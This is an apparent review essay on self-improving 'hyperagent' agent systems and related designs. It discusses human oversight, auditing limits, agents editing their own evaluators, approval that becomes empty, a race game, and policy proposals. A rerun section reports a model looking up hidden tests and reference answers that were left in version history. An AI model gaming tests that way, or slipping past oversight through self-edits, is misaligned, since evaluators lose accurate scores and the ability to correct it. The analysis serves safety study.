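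The robot task has a stronger check because the agent trains on walking and the test measures height. A trick that inflates the walking score is unlikely to help on the height test. A comparable check for paper review would be to have experts judge the program's reasons, or to test the program on papers with serious errors planted in them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend using several different measures and updating the evaluations from time to time.

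The logs make a thorough audit possible, but reading them all would take one person about 40 working weeks at 250 words a minute. The self-modification in a run amounts to an estimated 33 million tokens, or about 25 million words. Much of this is probably repeated text, and reading only the patches might take a few days. Patches show what changed, but a reader may need the transcript to understand why.

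Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that they maintained human oversight throughout, but their safety discussion doesn't describe what the overseers checked or how often. The published algorithm has no step where a person approves a change. People could stop a run or study it later, but each new version could become a parent without anyone reading its code. This seems reasonable for small experiments in a sandbox.

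### The authors' case for graded trust

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think self-modifying systems could eventually change far faster than people can audit or interpret them, and that today's safeguards may then become "increasingly strained or infeasible". They therefore don't want to define safety solely by absolute guarantees or a full understanding of the system. They see a central challenge in weighing the benefits, such as automated scientific discovery, against the risks and deciding how much to trust these systems. People might, for example, let a system act without continuous checking if it is transparent and controllable enough.

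People already trust complex software by degrees, and nobody can fully guarantee the behavior of a program that calls a large neural network. But the argument doesn't include a way to decide how much trust a system has earned, or a test result that would justify stopping. Rapid change makes that judgment harder, because evidence about one version may not apply to its descendants. If auditing takes a month and the system replaces its improvement procedure every day, each audit will be out of date by the time it is finished.

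The researchers keep parent selection and evaluation fixed partly for safety, but they want future hyperagents to modify both. They make progress towards this conditional on working out "sufficient safety considerations". Even so, letting agents edit their own evaluation would remove one of the clearest protections against gaming.

Schmidhuber dealt with a similar problem in the Gödel machine. People often asked whether the machine could replace its utility function with a bogus one that gave large rewards. Schmidhuber answered that it could rewrite the function only after proving the rewrite useful according to the current one. DGM-H requires no such proof, so a person or a separate fixed test would have to judge any evaluator that a hyperagent wrote.

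### Should people stay in the improvement step?

Three months before the hyperagent paper appeared, one of its authors, Jakob Foerster, argued for a different goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) call autonomous self-improvement "misguided" because it is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They want researchers to build AI that is good at doing research with people. People and AI would choose problems, create benchmarks, design experiments and analyze errors together, and each would help the other improve.

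They argue that major advances in AI have usually combined new training data with new methods, and that researchers found those combinations only after much effort and many dead ends. Because people and AI currently have different strengths, a partnership should find the next advance sooner. They also argue that a partnership is safer because people can steer the work at each step, whereas an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal. They still expect the process to lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself, but with people guiding it along the way.

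Weston and Foerster argue for a position but don't present an experiment comparing the two approaches. Their claim about speed seems weaker than their safety argument, because they also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and waiting for a person would then delay progress more. The safety argument doesn't depend on partnership being faster, since someone could reasonably accept slower progress in exchange for more control.

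The hyperagent experiments provide only weak evidence about which approach works better. The math grader that started from a handwritten prompt ended up better than the typical run that started from the plain program, but people took no part in the later edits. Researchers could test the question directly by giving three systems the same amount of compute. One would run alone, one would need a person's approval for edits to the meta agent, and in the third a person and the meta agent would plan each edit together. The researchers could then compare the final scores and count how many planted faults each system let through.

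The hyperagent paper cites the co-improvement essay in its discussion of trust. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher can study autonomous improvement without believing it is the best goal. But the hyperagent loop is close to what the essay argues against, because once a run starts, the system chooses and makes every edit without human involvement.

People could also keep some parts of the process and hand others over to agents. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) explores how humans and agents should share responsibility for assessing abilities, planning what to learn and reflecting on the results. DGM-H already divides the work to some extent, since people control the tasks and the scoring.

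### Can human approval remain meaningful?

Requiring a person's approval may not be enough if they can't understand what they are approving. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labeled the defendant high-risk. Experienced judges may already defer to such a program in a familiar setting, and Conitzer expects people to find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI that argues for the safety of an even more capable one.

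Conitzer also doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to set conditions for going ahead. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list such conditions at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so widely because the participants imagined different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that acts on its own in the physical world, and others one whose thinking people couldn't follow at all.

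Some researchers hope that AI will do the safety research. Conitzer calls fully automating this work a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did. If they got it wrong, nobody would be left in the process to correct it.

These arguments concern AI that designs better AI, a much larger step than rewriting the program around a frozen model, as hyperagents do. Conitzer also allows that self-improvement may fizzle out, and hyperagents did level off within a few hundred iterations. The experiments therefore seem to pose little danger. But the concern about empty approval applies even at this scale, because a reviewer who relies on the meta agent's own summary of a patch may approve a change that the summary misdescribes.

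### Why developers might go ahead anyway

Even developers who think self-improvement is dangerous may fear that a competitor will start first. Conitzer models this as a game between two players. Starting a self-improvement process is worth 1 to the player who starts it, and each process causes expected damage r to both players. Two processes cause expected damage of 2r if the risks add up, but only r if they don't, for example because such processes would either all be disastrous or all be harmless.

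| r | Do the risks add up? | Both start | One starts (starter / other) | Best choice for each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.5 each | 0.75 / −0.25 | Start |
| 0.75 | Yes | −0.5 each | 0.25 / −0.75 | Start |
| 1.5 | Yes | −2 each | −0.5 / −1.5 | Hold back |
| 1.5 | No | −0.5 each | −0.5 / −1.5 | Do the same as the other player |

If neither player starts, both get 0. With r at 0.75 and risks that add up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma: each player does better by starting, but both do better if neither starts than if both do. An agreement to hold back would need enforcement, because a player who broke it would gain 0.25.

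The last row is different. If one player has already started, the other might as well start too, which matches the common argument that someone will do it anyway. But if each trusts the other to hold back, neither has a reason to break the agreement, since they would lose 0.5 by doing so. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between the two assumptions about risk. The game leaves out many details, including how hard it is to agree on what counts as starting.

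### The British proposal and Meta's framework

Britain is now seeking an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named recursive self-improvement as the danger and said that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
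- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The government hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is consistent with what the hyperagent researchers expect of their own safeguards.

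The compact is still a proposal, and the statement doesn't define how much human involvement counts as control. The institute plans to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. The hyperagent project is already fairly open, because anyone can inspect its code and logs. The first guardrail would be harder to meet in a longer run by a more capable system, because people might not notice a problem in time to step in.

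Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains its safety rules for advanced models. The current version, dated 7 April 2026, has no threshold named for self-improvement. The closest is one of its "loss of control" outcomes, in which AI development speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. The hyperagent researchers have a similar worry about auditing.

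Meta tests for this in two stages. It first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If so, Meta checks whether the model can do research typical of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta, or substantially speeds up AI progress. One sign of such a speed-up would be a model mastering new benchmarks in several fields within six months of their release. Meta then does further analysis to decide whether the risk is high or critical.

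Under the 2025 version of the framework, the response to critical risk was "Stop". It is now "Develop with Mitigations", which lets work continue if Meta judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. This gives the company more discretion, much as the hyperagent researchers' idea of graded trust would.

The framework probably doesn't cover the hyperagent experiments. It applies to highly capable general-purpose models that Meta is developing for deployment, and the experiments used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework does cover scaffolding, the program around a model. Significant changes to scaffolding can require a new safety report, while systems with minor changes keep the underlying model's risk level.

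That rule may be a poor fit for a system that improves through many small patches, because each patch could count as minor even if together they greatly changed the agent's abilities. In the coding experiment, changes to the program alone about tripled the score on the full benchmark. A company using such a system on its own models could repeat the safety tests after a set number of patches, or whenever the agent's score had risen by a set amount.

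## Other designs for self-improving agents

Every self-improving agent system needs something to edit, something that makes the edits, and a way to choose which results to build on. In DGM-H, an evolving meta agent edits the whole program, and the system chooses which versions to build on by weighted random selection. Other researchers have designed these parts differently.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses a fixed meta agent to write new agents, a method called Meta Agent Search. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025, coauthored by Schmidhuber) changes how a DGM-like system picks parents. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents share their experience. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) evolves a separate program for each kind of task. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues,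 2026) also retrains the model. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the program and the model fixed and improves a shared set of notes.

| System | What changes | What makes the edits | How the system picks what to build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | Task agent and meta agent | The parent's own meta agent | A lottery that favors high scores and few children |
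| Meta Agent Search | The code of each new agent | A meta agent that never changes | The meta agent works from an archive of earlier designs |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | A coding agent's code | The parent agent | The scores of each agent's descendants |
| Group-Evolving Agents | The code of several coding agents | The parent agents, using pooled records | Score combined with novelty |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | The program for one kind of task, and the strategy for editing it | One frozen model | The model decides, using past versions and their rewards |
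| Multi-Agent Self-Supervision | Instructions for a team of agents, and the model's weights | The model that is being trained | The model's own comparisons of results |
| Knowledge-centric self-improvement | Shared notes | Fresh copies of a fixed agent | The agents discuss claims, and a model condenses them |

### Writing agents with a fixed meta agent

In Meta Agent Search, an agent is a single Python function, and a framework supplies the basic code for calling models. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design in words and turns it into code. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is new, and the system then scores the agent on validation tasks. If errors occur, the meta agent can try up to five times to fix them.

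The fixed-improver version of DGM-H replicates Meta Agent Search only loosely, because its meta agent gets no instructions to study earlier designs, review its idea or repair errors. That version's near-zero scores on paper review are therefore weak evidence of how Meta Agent Search would do on that task.

AI-designed agents often perform worse than human-designed ones. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), only 5 of 39 set-ups beat the average of the human-designed baseline. Four of the five used proprietary frontier models. The results date from June 2026, so newer models may do better.

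### Choosing parents by their descendants

DGM-H's selection rule gives a version no credit for producing strong descendants, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's potential for self-improvement from its descendants' benchmark scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to that potential.

Suppose version P scores 0.50 and its descendants average 0.44, while version Q scores 0.42 and its descendants average 0.53. If P and Q had equal numbers of children, the DGM would favor P for its higher score, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor Q because its descendants score higher on average.

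The growth score that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used to choose transfer hyperagents is similar, but they applied it only after the search finished. Using it during the search would be a natural change to DGM-H.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also connects the idea to Schmidhuber's original design, the Gödel machine. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every agent's descendants could simulate a Gödel machine's behavior. In practice, this value must be estimated because most of the possible descendants don't exist yet.

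The system also decides how much testing to do before it makes another version. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which builds on this work, it creates a new version whenever

(total task evaluations)^α ≥ number of versions

If α were 0.6, 100 evaluations would allow about 16 versions, and 1,000 would allow about 63. The average number of evaluations per version would rise from about 6 to 16, so early versions would get brief tests and the estimates would improve as the search went on. DGM-H instead gives every version that passes the first stage the same full set of tasks.

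The Huxley-Gödel Machine did better than earlier self-improving coding agents on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, and used less processor time. One of its agents, evolved with GPT-5-mini and then run with GPT-5, matched the best officially checked human-built agents on a third coding benchmark, another version of SWE-bench.

### Sharing experience within a group

In the DGM, each parent learns only from its own records, so a useful discovery on one branch may never reach another. Weng and colleagues instead select two parents at a time and pool their records, which include each parent's past code changes, its attempt at a task it failed, and the log of that attempt. OpenAI's o1 turns the pooled records into directions for each parent, which then edits its own code. A DGM-H meta agent can read the whole archive, but this isn't part of its starting instructions.

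Parents are chosen by a formula that rewards unusual agents:

selection score = performance × √novelty

Novelty is the average distance between an agent and the four agents most like it, based on which test tasks each one solves. An agent with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while a weaker agent with a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15 and ranks higher. Weng and colleagues call novelty a mild bias, which is true for most values, but an agent whose four nearest neighbors solve exactly the same tasks scores zero however well it performs.

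The method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while a system modeled on the DGM reached 56.7% and 68.3%. The researchers gave the DGM-style system twice as many iterations so that both systems produced about the same number of agents. Both switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 partway through. This keeps the comparison fair, but the model change may account for some of the method's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

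### Evolving a program for one kind of task

Zhou's system has three levels, all run by the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The bottom level is a harness that plays text-based games. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. An evolver rewrites the harness, and a meta-evolver rewrites the evolver's strategy, including how the evolver picks starting versions and which candidates it keeps. By design, the chain of improvers ends there, because the meta-evolver's own code never changes.

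The system can therefore change its own selection rule, which stays fixed in the main DGM-H experiments. But it cannot edit its top level, whereas a hyperagent can edit its whole improver.

Zhou ran five rounds of evolution on each of five games and switched off the model's extended reasoning during play, so that any gains had to come from the harness. Average progress through the games rose from 18.9% to 33.1% with a fixed strategy and to 41.4% when the meta-evolver could change the strategy. The fixed strategy accounted for about 63% of the gain, almost exactly the same share as the fixed improver in the DGM's run on SWE-bench. The match is probably a coincidence, but both results suggest that an unchanging improver can produce most of the gain.

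The benefit of the third level is also uncertain. Each run followed a single line of versions, so luck could explain part of the difference. On unseen puzzles from a sixth game, the system did about equally well with and without the meta-evolver. It scored 0.98 with it and 1.00 without it on one set, 1.00 and 0.96 on another, and 0.36 and 0.34 on the hardest.

In a game based on the dungeon crawler NetHack, progress never got above 0.2%. Zhou's explanation is that the model rarely did well enough to produce useful feedback, and a better harness can't supply abilities the model lacks.

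### Retraining the model

Lee and colleagues change the model as well. Their method, MASS, alternates between two loops.

In the inner loop, the model writes a workflow for a team of copies of itself. The workflow specifies each copy's role, what it must report, and the order in which the copies work. After the team does the task, the model compares the result with the best one so far, keeps the better workflow, and proposes another.

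In the outer loop, the team repeats each task 18 times with the best workflow, and the model ranks the results. The team then removes the workflow from the prompt and trains the model on records of the best attempts, so that it learns to follow the workflow without being told.

The researchers ran two cycles with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, using eight research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The first round of training used only 119 records. On four research benchmarks, the final model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's.

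That ratio reflects both better answers and shorter ones. On MLR-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On DSBench, which covers data science, the score rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, well within the variation between trials, so the gain in the ratio came almost entirely from shorter answers. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%.

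Lee and colleagues also tested the improver separately, much as the hyperagent component experiment did. The original model carried out its own workflows and those written by the model after it had been trained once. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results and preferred those from the trained model's workflows 64% of the time. The same model did the work in both cases, so the difference must come from the workflows. However, eight of the 12 tasks had been in the training set, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity.

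Changing weights has some advantages over changing code. A behavior learned through training takes up no space in the prompt and is available in every program that uses the model. Training can also improve several abilities at once. Lee and colleagues trained their model only on solving tasks, but when it judged results, its agreement with the outside judges also rose from 73% to 93%. A meta agent that edits a reviewer's prompt improves only that reviewer. Training can teach skills that are hard to put into written instructions, too.

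Training a model requires suitable hardware and access to its weights, which companies don't release for models such as Claude. The changes are also much harder to inspect, because a person can read a code patch and undo one line of it but can't do the same with a million altered weights. Retraining a model on its own output can reinforce its mistakes, and in the misevolution study it also made models less safe.

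*Harness-R1* (2026) trains the model that edits the program but leaves the model that does the tasks frozen. The editing model can then improve through training while its edits remain readable code.

### Independent runs of hyperagents

At least three groups have run hyperagents since April 2026. Wang and colleagues at Caltech used them as a baseline for their own method, in which agents share notes. A fresh agent attempts each unsolved task and posts what it learned. Other agents support or dispute its claims, and a model condenses the surviving claims into advice for the next generation.

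They gave each system 50 tasks and ten generations, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the cost. ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles, and SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench but harder.

| Tasks | Hyperagents | DGM | Shared notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 70% ($234) | Not run | 86.7% ($76) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% ($188) | Not run | 82.7% ($80) |
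| Polyglot | 52% ($190) | 58% ($281) | 68.0% ($126) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 42% ($431) | 54% ($713) | 64.0% ($208) |

As in the original comparison, the DGM produced better coding results, but at a higher cost. The researchers ran hyperagents and the DGM only once per benchmark, and their Polyglot results differ by three tasks. The runs were also short, with ten generations compared with 80 iterations in the original coding runs. The table leaves out the starting agents' scores, so it isn't clear how much either system improved.

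The shared-notes method's lead over hyperagents is hard to interpret. The method retires a task as soon as an agent solves it, so its score counts every task solved in any of up to ten attempts. An agent with an independent 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve 89% of tasks this way without learning anything. If the hyperagent score comes from one evolved agent, as in the original experiments, the comparison favors the shared notes.

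A separate test avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues froze the notes and gave them to Haiku 4.5 for 20 new ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that it had previously failed. It solved 23.3% with notes from its own runs and 13.3% without. The notes seem to help, though 20 puzzles is a small sample.

The Caltech group had to adapt the released code. They added support for ARC-AGI and SWE-bench Pro and a way to read Claude models' tool calls. They left the search algorithm unchanged.

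Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, tested hyperagents on six games, using newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The system played one game instance after another and could revise itself after each. They compared it with ACE, which edits only a playbook of advice, and AHE, which edits the prompts, tools and code around a model. They measured the share of the remaining gap that each system closed:

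share closed = (final score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

On new instances of the same difficulty, hyperagents improved in five of the six games and had the largest gain in three. Their share was 100% in two games, but the published numbers imply that the reference in those games was their own final score, so 100% means only that they came first. Skills also carried over to different kinds of game in five of eight tests.

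GPT-5.6 Sol classified every change that survived in the final programs and, more surprisingly, found that none of the hyperagents' changes affected the meta agent. The hyperagents were allowed to edit the whole codebase, but all their lasting improvements were to the part that played the games.

Xu and colleagues then applied the hyperagent method to an existing agent program and explicitly allowed it to edit its improver. In these runs, 20% to 45% of the surviving changes affected the improver. On one game, the program's score rose from 0.751 to 1.207 with a fixed improver and to 1.326 with an editable one. The gain with the fixed improver was about 79% of the gain with the editable one.

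This differs sharply from the original transfer test, in which the evolved meta agent accounted for nearly all of the gain. The most likely explanation is that letting an improver edit itself helps most when the initial version is poor, and may add only modestly to a good one. The original meta agent never learned where to find past results, while Xu and colleagues supplied feedback after every game and used stronger models.

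Another rerun, reported in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found a fault in the coding tests. The set-up left the hidden tests and reference solutions in the version history of the agent's working folder, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes looked them up. The hyperagent authors confirmed the problem, which also affects the DGM. The published coding runs used older models that may never have found the answers. Searching the public logs could settle whether they did, but until someone does, the coding scores deserve some caution.

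The same researchers couldn't get hyperagents to work with three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which produced only empty or broken patches. The method seems to need a model that is already good at editing code.

### AI that does research on models

A hyperagent leaves its model unchanged, so only people who adopt the improved program benefit. AI that does research leading to better models could have wider effects, because every program using those models would benefit. In MASS, the model does part of this work by writing the workflows and ranking the records for its own training, but people designed the method.

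The two kinds of work have different implications for forecasts of AI progress. Editing the program around a frozen model is cheap and quick, so developers could repeat it for each new model. But the model limits the gains, as the NetHack result shows, and some gains may disappear when a newer model does the same things unprompted. A forecaster could reasonably treat such editing as a boost to each generation of models rather than a source of ever-faster progress.

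Better programs could still speed up research indirectly. Suppose agents do work that takes 40% of a project's time, and the other 60% goes to waiting for training runs and experiments. If better programs made the agents three times as fast, the project would take 0.6 + 0.4/3, or 73%, of the original time. Research would go only about 1.4 times as fast, because the training runs and experiments would take as long as before.

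Using agents to do research on models could create a stronger feedback loop, since a better model may also be a better researcher. But each round needs new training runs, and someone has to check that the new model is better. The useful measurements are how much each round costs and whether later rounds bring larger gains than earlier ones.

MASS is a small example of such a loop, and its results are mixed. On three test tasks, the judges preferred the once-trained model to the original 53.9% of the time, and the twice-trained model to the once-trained one 60.8% of the time, which could indicate acceleration. On the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, the score rose from 28.8% to 30.4% and then to 31.7%, so the second gain was slightly smaller. Two rounds with a small model are too few to establish whether gains speed up or slow down.
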